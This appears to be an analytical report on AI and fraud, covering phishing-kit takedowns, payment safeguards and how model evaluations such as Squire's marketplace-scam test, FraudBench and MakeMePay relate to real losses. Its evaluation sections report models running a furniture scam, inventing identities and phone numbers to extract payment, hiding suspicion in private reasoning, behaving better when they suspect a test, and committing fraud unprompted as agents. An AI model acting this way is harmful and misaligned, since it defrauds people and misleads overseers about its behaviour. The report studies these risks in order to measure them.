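For a monthly fee, the phishing kit Lighthouse gave customers fake websites and tools for sending scam texts, according to Axios' *Google sues China-based scam operators flooding Americans' phones* (2025). Google sued Lighthouse's operators on 12 November 2025. By the next day, the operators had told customers that Lighthouse's cloud server had been blocked because of complaints, The Washington Times (2025) reports. Google told SecurityWeek that the service had shut down (*Google Says Chinese ‘Lighthouse’ Phishing Kit Disrupted Following Lawsuit*).

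The speed shows how much the customers depended on one supplier, but not how long the loss hurt them. In June 2026, seven months later, Google sued another China-based network that distributed phishing kits through Telegram, according to its *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more*. Lighthouse's former customers may or may not have moved to that network. Counts of scam texts before and after the shutdown would show whether the lawsuit reduced attempts, but neither Google nor the news reports give them.

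Most websites made with kits like Lighthouse were hosted by two large Chinese companies, Tencent and Alibaba, according to Krebs on Security (2025). A researcher it quoted thought that a court judgment might help Google persuade the companies to remove the sites, and that steady pressure could raise phishers' costs. Getting the hosts to act would probably achieve more than closing one kit, because it would affect the customers of every kit that uses those hosts.

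Raids on scam compounds remove workers, equipment and managers together. Alongside its action against Xinbi, the US government announced that a joint operation in Madagascar had closed 13 scam centres and led to the arrest of dozens of alleged leaders. Chinese crime groups ran these centres thousands of miles from Southeast Asia's compounds, so closing compounds in one region doesn't stop the business elsewhere. Officials did not say how many people the centres were contacting or how much money they took.

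### Payment checks and reimbursement

Banks can also stop a fraud after the victim has decided to pay. British banks check whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account, and they can delay a suspicious payment for a few days. Since October 2024 they have had to reimburse most people tricked into a domestic transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms split the cost, which gives the receiving firm a reason to look for mule accounts among its customers.

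Recorded cases of authorised fraud did not clearly fall after the reimbursement rule took effect. The rule probably contributed little to the fall in 2024, because it covered only the last three months of that year. In 2025, its first full year, cases rose by 7%. The rule may still have prevented a larger rise. It also gives victims a strong reason to report, which would raise the count, and it doesn't cover international transfers, so fraudsters can ask for those instead.

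Singapore went further in July 2025 by letting police restrict the bank account of someone who is about to pay a scammer and won't believe a warning. That person is fully deceived but loses nothing while the restriction lasts. A controlled comparison of payments with and without delays would be more informative than national totals, because AI, publicity and reporting habits affect those totals too.

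### Are these inputs scarce at all?

Critics of takedowns argue that fraudsters can rent nearly everything cheaply and that supply grows with demand. By September 2026, the marketplace Xinbi alone had more than 4,600 vendors, and competition among that many sellers should keep prices low. Robinson says dozens of identical marketplaces are ready to replace Xinbi, and calls for action against the companies they all depend on.

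The cost of fake Twitter accounts that work supports this view, at least over a few weeks. In the early 2010s, researchers spent about $5,000 on 120,000 fake accounts from 27 sellers, or about four cents each. They then helped Twitter find and suspend millions of similar accounts. Immediately afterwards, 90% of the new accounts they bought didn't work when delivered, and two weeks later 50% didn't. Sellers didn't change their prices, but the cost of a working account rose tenfold, to about 40 cents, and then fell to about eight cents.

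Such price rises matter more once AI has made the writing cheap. Suppose the 20-cent attempt in the worked example consists of 18 cents of labour and two cents of accounts and delivery. If the price of accounts and delivery doubles, an attempt costs 22 cents, only 10% more. If AI has removed the labour cost, the same rise doubles the cost of an attempt, from two cents to four.

The 900,000 extra targets in that example are worth 12 cents each on average, so the fraudster would still pursue them if each cost four cents to pursue. A tenfold rise from the original cost, to 20 cents, would make them unprofitable. A Twitter-style purge could therefore cancel the extra volume that AI makes possible, but most of the effect would be gone two weeks later, so defenders would have to repeat the purge constantly.

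Laundering seems to be a more valuable input than a phishing kit. Huione Guarantee required a security deposit from vendors, typically a few thousand dollars for phishing kits or malware and $20,000 to $70,000 for money laundering. TRM Labs attributes the difference to the risk and the sums involved, so it isn't direct evidence of a shortage. But a large deposit makes it harder for a small launderer to start.

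Supplying more laundering capacity also pays well. In the worked example, the operation that deceives 140 people can collect from only 80 of them. A 40% cut of the other 60 payments would bring launderers $48,000 before their own costs. Unless police or banks keep newcomers out, someone will probably supply the missing capacity and raise the limit of 80 victims.

Evidence from McColo, the spam shops and the Telegram marketplaces suggests that critics of the cash-out limit are mostly right about periods of several months or more. Criminals replaced hosting in about four months and marketplaces in a few weeks, and most of the spam shops that lost a bank found another. The limit is more realistic for a few weeks after a crackdown, or for a newcomer without contacts. Over a year, a large operation can probably launder whatever it steals with AI's help, though it may have to pay launderers a larger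 share.

### Where AI supplies a missing input

AI can also produce some of the inputs themselves. In that case it can increase fraud without making any message cheaper or more convincing.

The phishing network Google sued in June 2026 appears to have used Gemini, Google's own AI model, to create sites imitating Google, YouTube, the US Postal Service and New York's road toll service, according to WinBuzzer's *Google Sues Alleged AI Phishing Network Over Scam Texts* (2026). An FBI official said the operation had harmed hundreds of thousands of victims, but nothing in the case shows how many fewer it would have harmed if it had used ordinary templates instead.

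Using generative AI to build fake websites would save an established fraudster little money. In the worked example, getting the $200 replica investment site free would raise the $30,000 profit by less than 1%. AI could matter more after a takedown. When Lighthouse lost its server, its customers lost their source of fake websites. A general-purpose AI model could have produced replacements the same day, but the customers would still have needed somewhere to host the sites and a way to send the texts.

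Forged documents can reassure doubtful victims, like the fake bar association cards in the False Witness scam. They can also raise cash-out capacity, because a fake identity document that gets past a bank's checks opens an account that can receive stolen money. Xinbi's vendors sold fake identification, and Tudou's sold face-swapping, voice-cloning and deepfake tools, according to Security Affairs' *Telegram-based illicit billionaire marketplace Tudou Guarantee stopped transactions*. Criminals sold forged papers long before generative AI, so these sales alone don't show that AI has made forgeries cheaper or better.

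Face-swapping tools could matter most at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges that check identity by video or selfie. If a synthetic face passes, a fraudster can open an account without recruiting a real person to lend their name. Sales figures don't measure how often this works, because vendors also sell the tools for deceiving victims on video calls. Researchers could measure the success rate by testing synthetic identities against real checks with the bank's permission. They could then follow the accounts opened this way to see how much money can move through them before the bank closes them.

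Even a modest success rate could be valuable to a fraudster who is short of accounts. If new accounts raised the example's cash-out capacity from 80 victims to 100, the operation with the more convincing messages would make $90,000 instead of $66,000. It would deceive the same number of people, but 20 more of them would lose their money.

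## What tests of a model on its own have found

Most tests of a new model are model-only evaluations, because a developer can't let the model defraud real people. Some score the information the model gives a would-be fraudster, which affects how many people can take up fraud. Others test whether the model will do the fraudster's work, which affects the cost per attempt. Still others measure how well it persuades, which affects the conversion rate.

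### What a model tells a would-be fraudster

The most thorough test of the information models give is Mai and colleagues' *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, from the AI Security Institute. It explains that real cases don't settle the question because criminals conceal fraud and reports don't always specify which model the criminals used. The researchers therefore wrote questions that someone planning a romance scam, a CEO impersonation or an identity theft might ask, and police and policy experts checked the scenarios.

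Each test was a series of 12 fixed questions, two for each of six stages of a fraud. The researchers tested 20,088 combinations of 14 models and various settings. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded every answer from 1 to 6 on two scales. One measured whether a criminal could use the answer as it stood, and the other whether it offered more than a web search would.

| Score | Ready-to-use material | Share of answers | Information | Share of answers |
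|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Refusal or generic advice | 88.5% | Refusal or what a basic search finds | 67.5% |
| 3 | Draft that needs more work | 5.9% | Better organised than manual research | 25.0% |
| 4–6 | Usable at once, or a working tool | 5.6% | Detailed guidance, or new insights | 7.5% |

(The middle row is what remains after subtracting the published shares from 100%.)

Mai and colleagues conclude that the models gave relatively minimal uplift through information, which fairly describes the results on the first scale. Although the test was designed to measure knowledge, about a third of the answers scored 3 or more on the second scale, which means they would have saved a fraudster at least some research time.

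The averages were low, but the models also differed widely. Two of the 14 were "uncensored", meaning retrained to remove their safeguards. They scored 4 or more for ready-to-use material in 22.5% of answers, or nearly three in a run of 12 questions. The rate for the other 12 models was roughly 4%, judging by how many settings the researchers tested for each model. A fraudster can choose the most helpful model, so the average across all 14 understates the help available.

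The scores mostly reflect how willing the models were to help rather than how capable they were. When the questions didn't state a criminal purpose, an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the highest predicted average for ready-to-use material, at 3.26. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far more capable, had the lowest, at 1.45. Larger and newer models did not generally score higher.

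Experts judged from experience what a web search would find, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no unassisted searches to compare with. If ordinary searches turn up more than the experts assumed, fewer than a third of the answers offered anything extra. A better test would give some people a model and others only a search engine, and compare the plans they produce.

The grading is also imperfect. On ready-to-use material, GPT-4.1 agreed with human experts less closely than the experts agreed with each other. In one case, it gave a 4 to an answer in which an uncensored model wrote backstories for dating profiles but advised the user to be honest and not to invent a persona.

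The questions came in versions for a non-technical criminal, a technical one and an organised group, and all three got about the same amount of help. Nobody tried to use the answers, so this doesn't show that AI helps novices and professionals equally. A template that saves a professional ten minutes might let a novice carry out a fraud they couldn't manage without it.

The study covers only text, although much reported AI fraud involves images and video. The researchers made only basic attempts to get around safeguards and expect that more skilled attempts could get more help from the models. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for models available in late 2026.

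### Whether a model will do the talking

Squire, a researcher at the security company F-Secure, tested whether ten current models were willing to carry out a marketplace scam in which a buyer pays for the delivery of free furniture that never arrives. The scam requires no special knowledge, only someone to answer messages. Squire gave the models plain instructions to play the seller, without trying to get around their safeguards, and recorded what happened to the buyer's money.

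The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), usually by the third turn. Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation. Two people checked samples of the automated labels. The first coded 100 conversations without seeing the labels and agreed with 92% of the outcomes.

Each model also played the buyer, in four versions that all wanted the furniture but needed different amounts of reassurance. How often the buyer paid depended on which version the model was instructed to play. The table leaves out conversations in which the seller refused to play or stopped to warn the buyer.

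| Buyer | What the buyer needs before paying | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | An account to pay into | 89% |
| Progressive | Also a delivery date and stable terms | 87% |
| Cautious | Also some reassurance, such as paying half now | 92% |
| Guarded | Evidence of a real, findable person | 21% |

The instructions nearly guarantee the first three rates. A buyer that needs only an account to pay into will pay almost any seller that names one, so these rates show that the models would run the scam, not that they were persuasive. The overall 61% also depends on Squire's choice to use each kind of buyer equally often.

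The guarded buyer was a harder test. It made 50 payments, 46 of them to Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, which invented the identity the buyer asked for. Kimi gave a made-up phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16. But the rules confined both sides to the chat, so the buyer couldn't call the number, as a real buyer could.

Using one model for both roles also mixes up the seller's skill with the buyer's gullibility. A model trained to be more suspicious will be a warier buyer and so appear to be a safer seller. The instructions also told the buyer that it was in a simulation, which may have made it more cooperative. Squire suggests using one fixed model as the buyer in future tests, which would make the sellers easier to compare.

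Running both sides of the conversations cost about 2.5 cents per payment on average. DeepSeek, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM cost less than half a cent per payment, while Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 13 cents, mainly because its buyers seldom paid. DeepSeek's 120 conversations cost at most nine cents in total. At that price, a single $70 payment would cover the computing for more than 90,000 conversations.

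At such prices, the fake accounts that Squire left out of the test matter more to the total cost than the computing. An eight-cent account used for a single conversation would cost about 100 times as much as running DeepSeek for that conversation.

### Why "minimal uplift" and "most models will run the scam" are compatible

The two studies appear to disagree about how much AI helps fraudsters because one scored the information a model gave and the other scored the work it did. Squire's instructions already contained the whole scheme, including the price, the payment apps and the offer to split the fee. A model that explained this scheme would score low on the information scale, since anyone can find the scheme with a search, but it could still save a fraudster hours of typing.

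If a worker who earns only $2.25 an hour needs five minutes for one of these chats, the labour costs about 19 cents. AI can run both sides of the chat for an average of 1.5 cents. That cuts the cost of a conversation by more than 90%, even though the fraudster learns nothing new.

Other research suggests that the same model behaves differently depending on its role. *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) contains 159 scenarios, based on US court cases, in which a business could gain by misstating or hiding something important. In one, the model can describe product tests as "independent" even though the company paid for them. The instructions never tell the model to deceive anyone.

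Each of 20 models was tested on every scenario in three roles. The rate of fraud across the models was 3.0% when they advised a user, 14.7% when they drafted messages for the user to send, and 21.4% when they acted on the user's behalf, about seven times the rate for advising.

Mai and colleagues mostly asked models for advice or drafts, while Squire had models act. FraudBench gives some reason to expect a higher rate of harmful behaviour when models act, even if the models are identical. But the two studies also used different models and different frauds, so the models' role probably explains only part of the difference in their results.

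FraudBench also raises the possibility, not covered by the other tests, that AI could commit fraud for users who never asked for it. The models hid facts more often than they misstated them. In Kolt's results, some models committed almost no fraud and others committed it in over 40% of cases. Telling the models to obey the law lowered the rate, and telling them to maximise profit raised it. A business that asks its AI agent only to increase sales could therefore add to the number of frauds without intending to. These would mostly be misleading commercial dealings, not the scams that send money to mule accounts.

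### Safe outcomes without a refusal

Squire's results show why counting how often a model refuses harmful requests, as many safety tests do, can rank models wrongly. The table gives the outcomes of each model's 120 conversations. "Pay on delivery" means the seller stayed in its role but agreed to take no payment until the furniture arrived.

| Model | Refused or warned | Pay on delivery | Buyer left, or nothing settled | Buyer paid in advance |
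|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 88 | 0 | 25 |
| Muse Spark | 55 | 1 | 6 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 41 | 1 | 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 0 | 12 | 19 | 89 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 29 | 1 | 90 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 0 | 1 | 27 | 92 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 4 | 4 | 99 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 102 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 2 | 13 | 104 |

Buyers lost money more than twice as often with Muse as with Opus, because Opus usually turned the scam into an honest sale. Counting only refusals and warnings makes Muse look about eight times as safe as Opus. Opus openly declined to follow the script in 44 of its 88 pay-on-delivery conversations, and in the other 44 its messages would have looked like an ordinary sale.

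Sonnet and GPT gave buyers much more limited protection. GPT agreed to payment on delivery only with the guarded buyer, who also accounted for 30 of the 41 cases in which Sonnet agreed to it. The credulous buyer paid GPT in all 30 conversations and Sonnet in 28. These models gave way to a buyer who insisted, which protects the people least likely to fall for the scam. In a further 40 conversations in which GPT had more time to reason, all 30 of the less guarded buyers still paid.

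Opus, by contrast, protected the credulous buyer more often than the cautious one (in 23 of 30 conversations, compared with 16), because the cautious buyer was willing to pay half in advance. Reporting only the average payment rate would hide this difference, which matters because fraudsters look for credulous people.

Models that recognised the scam often stopped, but not always. In 472 conversations the seller treated the deal as a possible scam in its reasoning or messages, and in 133 of those the buyer still paid. Sonnet, for example, reasoned that the sale was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver", although it had no furniture. In 130 of the 133, the suspicion appeared only in the model's private reasoning, so no one reading the messages, including the buyer, would have seen it.

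In a test where both parties were models, Muse, the seller, sometimes told the buyer not to send money. The buyer's reasoning shows that it treated some of these warnings as malicious instructions planted in the chat. In three conversations, the seller then returned to the scam and the buyer paid. A human buyer would probably take such a warning more seriously.

Some of the good behaviour may also have been a response to being tested. In 90 of the 934 conversations with readable reasoning, the seller suspected that the situation wasn't real. Opus accounted for 38 of these, and in nine of the 38 it cited the payment address, which ended in "example.com", in its reasoning. Opus might protect fewer buyers if it saw no signs of a test.

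### What developers report about current models

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, mostly describe how safely a model responds to harmful requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when someone asks it, as an agent, to commit fraud or help plan a violent attack. GPT-6 Astra could be safer than the older model and still commit fraud fairly often. Squire tested a different OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol Pro, so the payment rate in that test doesn't test the claim about GPT-6 Astra.

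Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. It added that finding no failures in these tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The same caution applies to a fraud test that uses one scam and one set of instructions.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model usually gives harmless answers to single harmful requests, rarely refuses innocent ones, and behaves similarly to Claude Opus 4.8 in longer conversations. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model raises concerns about a request's purpose earlier in a conversation than previous models did. These are general measures that don't single out fraud.

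In Squire's test, the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised the scam in 105 conversations, and the buyer still paid in 65 of them. Both findings could be right, because a model that questions the person giving it instructions may not raise the same concern while playing a seller, when it can talk only to the buyer. Developers could check this by running both kinds of test on the same model and publishing what happened to the buyer's money alongside the share of safe responses.

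### Persuading a model to pay

Older tests measured persuasion by having one model try to get money from another. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and another plays a "mark" who has just received $100 and should spend it rationally. The test measures how often the mark pays and what share of the available money the con artist gets.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) gives results for 1,000 conversations with GPT-4o as the target. The released version of o1 received a payment in 27% of them and got 4% of the money, or roughly $15 per payment. The version without safety measures received a payment in 24% but got 5% of the money. Safety measures greatly reduced both figures for two related models, o1-mini and o1-preview, so a low score can reflect those measures rather than a lack of skill at deception.

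The model that is paid most often may not get the most money. In OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, GPT-4.5 was paid in 57% of conversations, the highest rate, but the deep research model got the most money, 21% of the total. GPT-4.5 asked for small amounts, such as $2 or $3. At $3 each, its 570 payments would have brought in $1,710, compared with $21,000 for deep research.

Unlike Squire's test, MakeMePay used the same mark for every con artist, which makes the comparison between models fairer. But no person played the con artist, so the results don't show whether AI is better or worse than a human at conning the mark. The $100 was also imaginary, so the mark had no real money to lose.

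The result also depends heavily on the mark's instructions. The AI Security Institute has adapted MakeMePay to work with models from other companies, and Inspect Evals' *Make Me Pay* describes three versions of the mark: one that is cautious and rational, one that expects deception and is told to give nothing away, and one that wants to give the money away as soon as possible. The same con artist could look ineffective against the second mark and highly effective against the third. The test also runs only 20 conversations by default. If the mark paid in five of them, the 95% confidence interval for the payment rate would run from about 11% to 47%, too wide to distinguish most models.

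In Google DeepMind's Money Talks test, a chatbot tried to persuade participants to give part of their study bonus to charity. *Gemma 2* (2024), the company's report on an open model, found no significant difference in donations among people who talked to Gemma 2, people who talked to one of the company's Gemini models, and people whom the researchers asked for a donation without a chatbot.

Results from simulated victims may not carry over to people. MakeMePay found large differences between models in how much money they got from GPT-4o, while in Money Talks, talking to a model had no clear effect on how much people gave. The two tests used different models and requests, and today's models may be more persuasive. Still, a small request that works on GPT-4o won't necessarily work on a person, and a model that gets more money from GPT-4o may just be better at exploiting tendencies particular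 to GPT-4o.

OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4.5 card that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion, because real-world risk also depends on personalisation, distribution at scale and how people encounter the content over time. It had seen repeated exposure and emotional reliance in real influence operations, and a test with a single conversation about $100 includes neither. OpenAI rated persuasion risk as medium in both the o1 and GPT-4.5 cards. The card for its next reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, was the first to use a new version of its risk framework, which no longer has persuasion as a main category.

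*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated a social platform where many AI agents interacted and some attempted 28 common types of online fraud. The fraudsters could post publicly, approach other users and work together. Cooperation more than doubled their impact on the simulated population, and longer conversations made the other agents less vigilant. Unlike a test of a single conversation, this design can measure how many users a group of fraudsters reaches as well as how often a conversation succeeds. But the victims are models, and the fraudsters start with working accounts and an audience.

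## How a test result relates to fraud in the world

A model's test score isn't enough to predict how many more people will lose money to fraud. Someone also has to estimate what the score means for the number of fraudsters, the attempts each one makes, the conversion rate and the loss per victim. The most detailed estimates of this kind come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published nine of its risk models, most of which concern hacking and one of which covers a phishing fraud.

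### SaferAI's phishing model

The fraudster in this model is an amateur with several days and at most $1,000 to spend. They research a small firm or regional bank, use phishing to get into an employee's inbox, and change the payment details on a genuine invoice.

The researchers estimated how much harm such frauds would do without AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a hypothetical AI that solves every task in two hacking benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They considered efficacy uplift (a higher probability of success), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (the ability to attack larger, richer or better-defended victims). Target uplift has no formula, so they looked for it by comparing attacks on small and large targets. They found no clear sign of it for ransomware and mixed signs for attacks on infrastructure.

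They used Shapley values to divide the growth in harm among its causes. This standard method averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could change. Because these factors multiply, this amounts to the logarithmic split used earlier.

With AI as of October 2025, expected harm grew more for phishing than for any of the other eight scenarios. Phishing also had one of the two largest increases in volume, and its probability of success rose. But attempts per attacker were not the largest contributor in any scenario. The estimates assumed that attackers who strike more often are more likely to get caught and to run short of infrastructure.

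These results are compatible because volume also grows when new people take up fraud. The table gives two invented examples, with each factor's share of the growth in brackets.

| Factor | Many newcomers | Broad growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fraudsters | ×3 (50%) | ×2 (30%) |
| Attempts per fraudster | ×1.5 (18%) | ×2 (30%) |
| Probability of success | ×2 (32%) | ×2.5 (40%) |
| Loss per victim | unchanged | unchanged |
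| Volume uplift | ×4.5 | ×4 |
| Total harm | ×9 | ×10 |

Volume accounts for most of the growth in both columns, although attempts per fraudster are not the largest factor in either. Success is the largest single factor in the right-hand column only because volume is split into the number of fraudsters and the attempts each one makes. So the result for attempts per fraudster means only that the largest contributor to phishing was the number of fraudsters, their success rate or the loss per victim. It doesn't mean that AI works mainly by making attacks more successful.

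### How far to trust the phishing estimates

The phishing estimates came from an AI model. Nine human experts worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as five imaginary security specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

Claude and human experts both estimated the ransomware scenario. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If its phishing estimates have the same bias, they understate the number of attacks relative to the success rate. Human experts might have expected ten times as many attacks where Claude expected three times as many. The humans could also be wrong, because nobody has data linking benchmark scores to real attacks.

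Another weakness is that both benchmarks test hacking. Cybench consists of security puzzles, and BountyBench uses flaws in real software. The researchers had no suitable benchmark for social engineering (manipulating people), so they used hacking scores as a proxy. The human experts had the same difficulty with ransom negotiations. They pointed out that models that coded well used to negotiate well too, because all their abilities improved together, but that newer training methods have weakened this link.

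The risk models also assume that attackers get around every safeguard. They would therefore give the same phishing estimate for two AI models with equal hacking scores, even if one refuses to run scams and the other runs them. Their estimate of the number of attackers depends on the benchmark score but not directly on how profitable attacks become, although profit attracts new attackers.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their numbers to make decisions, and that advice is clearly right for phishing. Their estimates are useful mainly because they separate the number of fraudsters from the number of attempts each one makes, which few other studies do.

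### What capability scores leave out

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that evaluators also need to study whether attackers would adopt a model and how much damage they could do with it. In their case study of language models as assistants for cyberattacks, the models usually complied but were only moderately accurate. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate because the help gave attackers a limited advantage. They recommend modelling attackers' behaviour more realistically and using economic measures.

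AI companies' safety rules have a similar gap. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that most developers define dangerous cyber capabilities by what a model can do. Meta's 2025 framework starts from the harm instead, and one of its thresholds covers fraud. A model would reach that threshold by automating a scam such as romance-baiting from start to finish for "significantly less" than such services cost on the black market. The automation would have to include evading detection, working across several platforms and moving the money.

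This threshold is unusually useful for assessing fraud because it includes complementary inputs and a baseline. But that baseline, black-market prices, is wrong for newcomers with no criminal contacts. An AI that cost slightly more than hired criminals wouldn't meet the threshold, even though it could let many of these newcomers start committing fraud.

### Four ways a test can mislead

The hypothetical operation from earlier makes 100,000 attempts at 20 cents each, keeps $1,200 from each of 50 victims and pays $10,000 in fixed costs. The table compares the result a persuasion test would give with the effect on the operation. In the last two rows, the fraudster stops sending messages once the mule accounts are full.

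| What AI changes | Persuasion test | Victims | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts cost a tenth as much | No gain | 50 → 140 | $30,000 → $138,000 |
| Messages convince twice as many people | Doubled | 50 → 100 | $30,000 → $90,000 |
| Messages convince twice as many people, but accounts can handle only 50 victims | Doubled | 50 → 50 | $30,000 → $40,000 |
| Forged documents raise account capacity from 25 victims to 50 | No gain | 25 → 50 | $10,000 → $30,000 |

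The largest rise in victims comes with no gain on the test, and one of the two doubled scores comes with no extra victims at all. (The first row assumes, as before, that the fraudster keeps the same budget and that the extra targets convert at a fifth of the old rate.)

Which row applies depends on the type of fraud and who commits it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, advises companies to map out misuse scenarios and find the stages where an attacker would need AI or benefit greatly from it. For fraud, this mapping should be done before choosing a test.

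### When AI mainly cuts costs

If AI mainly saves labour, tests of persuasion and information understate the risk, because a model can be no more convincing than a worker and know nothing a worker doesn't, yet do the work for much less. A more useful measure is the cost of a conversation that reaches its intended end:

> cost per completed conversation = (computing + accounts + human time) / share of conversations completed

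The costs in brackets are averages over all conversations, including those that fail. A five-minute chat costs about 19 cents in labour at the global average wage. Suppose an AI uses two cents of computing per chat, needs a minute of human help on average and completes 80% of its chats. Leaving out the cost of accounts, each completed chat then costs about seven cents, a saving of 62%. An evaluator who counted only the computing would put the saving at 89%.

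Evaluators should also report the human minutes per completed chat, because wages vary so much between a scam compound and an American call centre. In this example, AI cuts that time from 5 minutes to 1.25, and readers can apply whatever wage they think is right. Researchers could measure the time without defrauding anyone by having workers chat with simulated victims, with and without the model.

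A related approach tests whether AI reduces the resources needed for the most demanding steps of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues developed it for cyberattacks in 2025, starting from more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). They asked experts to identify bottlenecks, meaning steps that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources, and then measured how much AI reduced the resources those steps required.

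In the Myanmar scam division, 87% of the staff did the typing. If AI did nine tenths of that work at negligible cost, the division would need 78% less labour, and most of the remaining staff would be doing other jobs, such as laundering the money. Even if AI did all the typing perfectly and for free, the division would save no more than 87% of its labour, so the next test should cover the other jobs. Headcount is only a rough guide to cost, though, because senior staff probably earn more.

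SaferAI looks for bottlenecks mainly by asking where attacks are likely to fail. It thinks this likelihood may suit more kinds of risk than cost does. For fraud, this method can miss AI's main effect. A scam worker can nearly always send the next message, so AI can hardly raise that step's chance of success, even if it removes most of the labour. To save the experts' time, the cyber study didn't ask how AI would affect steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. Any labour saved on those steps could appear only as more attackers or more attempts, and Claude estimated both lower than the human experts did.

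### When AI mainly makes fraud more convincing

A persuasion test comes closest to measuring the success rate of fraud, but it overstates the risk if the simulated victim is easier to fool than a person, or if people who click or chat drop out before they pay. It understates the risk if the simulated victim is unusually wary, or if the test ends after one conversation when a real fraudster would spend weeks building trust.

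A better trial would involve real people and something close to a payment. Researchers could give volunteers $20 to keep, have a persuader try to get some of it, and return any losses afterwards. The volunteers would have to agree in advance to be deceived, without knowing when it would happen. They might still risk study money more easily than their savings, but the trial would measure whether they handed over money, while most phishing trials end when someone clicks a link.

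The trial should compare AI with both ordinary spam and a skilled human, using the same kind of offer for all three. The best-known phishing experiment didn't do this. The trial would also need many more people than the 101 in that experiment. The table gives the approximate number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level.

| Share who pay in the two groups | People needed per group |
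|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 |

A trial with a few hundred people per group could therefore show that AI beats spam by a wide margin. Showing that AI slightly beats a human expert would take thousands per group, so a finding of "no significant difference from human experts" in a small trial is weak evidence that the two are equal.

A trial with a fixed number of messages also can't measure how many new fraudsters a higher success rate would attract.

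### When another input limits the fraud

If a fraudster already deceives as many people as their mule accounts can handle, a model-only evaluation overstates how many more victims AI will create. In the table of four changes, the operation whose mule accounts were already full gained only the $10,000 it saved by sending half as many messages.

Some of the human experts in SaferAI's study argued that the hardest barrier for a newcomer to ransomware is getting an established gang to work with them, rather than technical skill. The ransomware group LockBit, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts thought newcomers could work alone with old, publicly available code, though victims may not take threats from an unknown group seriously. A newcomer who uses AI to write code would still have to get the deposit or the reputation some other way.

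Evaluators seldom know a fraudster's limit, so they should report results for several possible limits. When messages become twice as convincing, the example operation gains no victims if its accounts can handle only 50 people, 25 victims if they can handle 75, and 50 victims if they can handle 100 or more. The lowest limit suits newcomers and the first weeks after a crackdown, while the highest suits established groups over a year.

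### When AI supplies the missing input

A test of messages or conversations would not measure a model's ability to forge identity documents that open bank accounts. A test that asked a grader whether the documents looked genuine could overstate that ability, because a document that convinces the grader may still fail a bank's checks.

Finding out whether AI helps novices complete a whole fraud requires an end-to-end test in a closed setting. Researchers could build a mock bank that uses real identity-checking software, with the supplier's permission, and add a private phone network, fake websites and volunteers to play the victims. Some novices would attempt the fraud with AI and others without it, and the researchers would record where each one got stuck.

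Suppose a fraud has five stages. Novices can never do one of them, opening an account to receive the money, so they complete no frauds, even though they succeed at each of the other four 90% of the time. If AI gets them a working account half the time, they complete about 33% of their attempts, but a test of only the other four stages would find no improvement.

Uplift ratios also fail when the success rate without AI is zero, because calculating them would mean dividing by zero. Murray and colleagues had the same problem with kinds of attack that don't yet happen, because the starting numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero. Evaluators should therefore report the number of completed frauds with and without AI, as well as any ratio.

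A closed test leaves out much of what stops real fraud. The mock bank won't change its defenses in response to thousands of attempts, and no messaging app will ban the accounts. A successful test would show that AI can supply the missing input, but not how long that input would keep working.

### Records of real misuse

After release, AI companies can check these predictions against their own records. In June 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts that had used AI for cyber operations. Anthropic rated how much the AI helped each account, and the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year studied to 56% in the second. The accounts were involved in hacking, not specifically in fraud, and the increase could partly reflect better detection of serious attackers.

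Similar records for fraud could separate the two parts of volume. The number of new fraudsters each month would show whether AI was attracting newcomers, and the number of targets per fraudster would show whether each one was attempting more fraud. Companies would have to link accounts that belong to the same person, because otherwise a banned fraudster who opened ten new accounts would be counted as ten newcomers.

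The main difficulty is that a company doesn't know how many fraudsters it misses. It could estimate this by having testers pose as fraudsters without telling the staff who detect fraud. If the staff caught 40 of 100 testers, 200 detected fraudsters would suggest about 500 in total. Real criminals may hide better than testers, so the true number could be higher. The company would also need to repeat the exercise regularly, or an improvement in detection would look like a rise in fraud.

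### The case for testing a model alone

In a model-only evaluation, a developer can run the same scam script with the same simulated victim on every new model and see whether the result changes. Real fraud changes constantly, so a rise in losses after a release could have many causes other than the new model.

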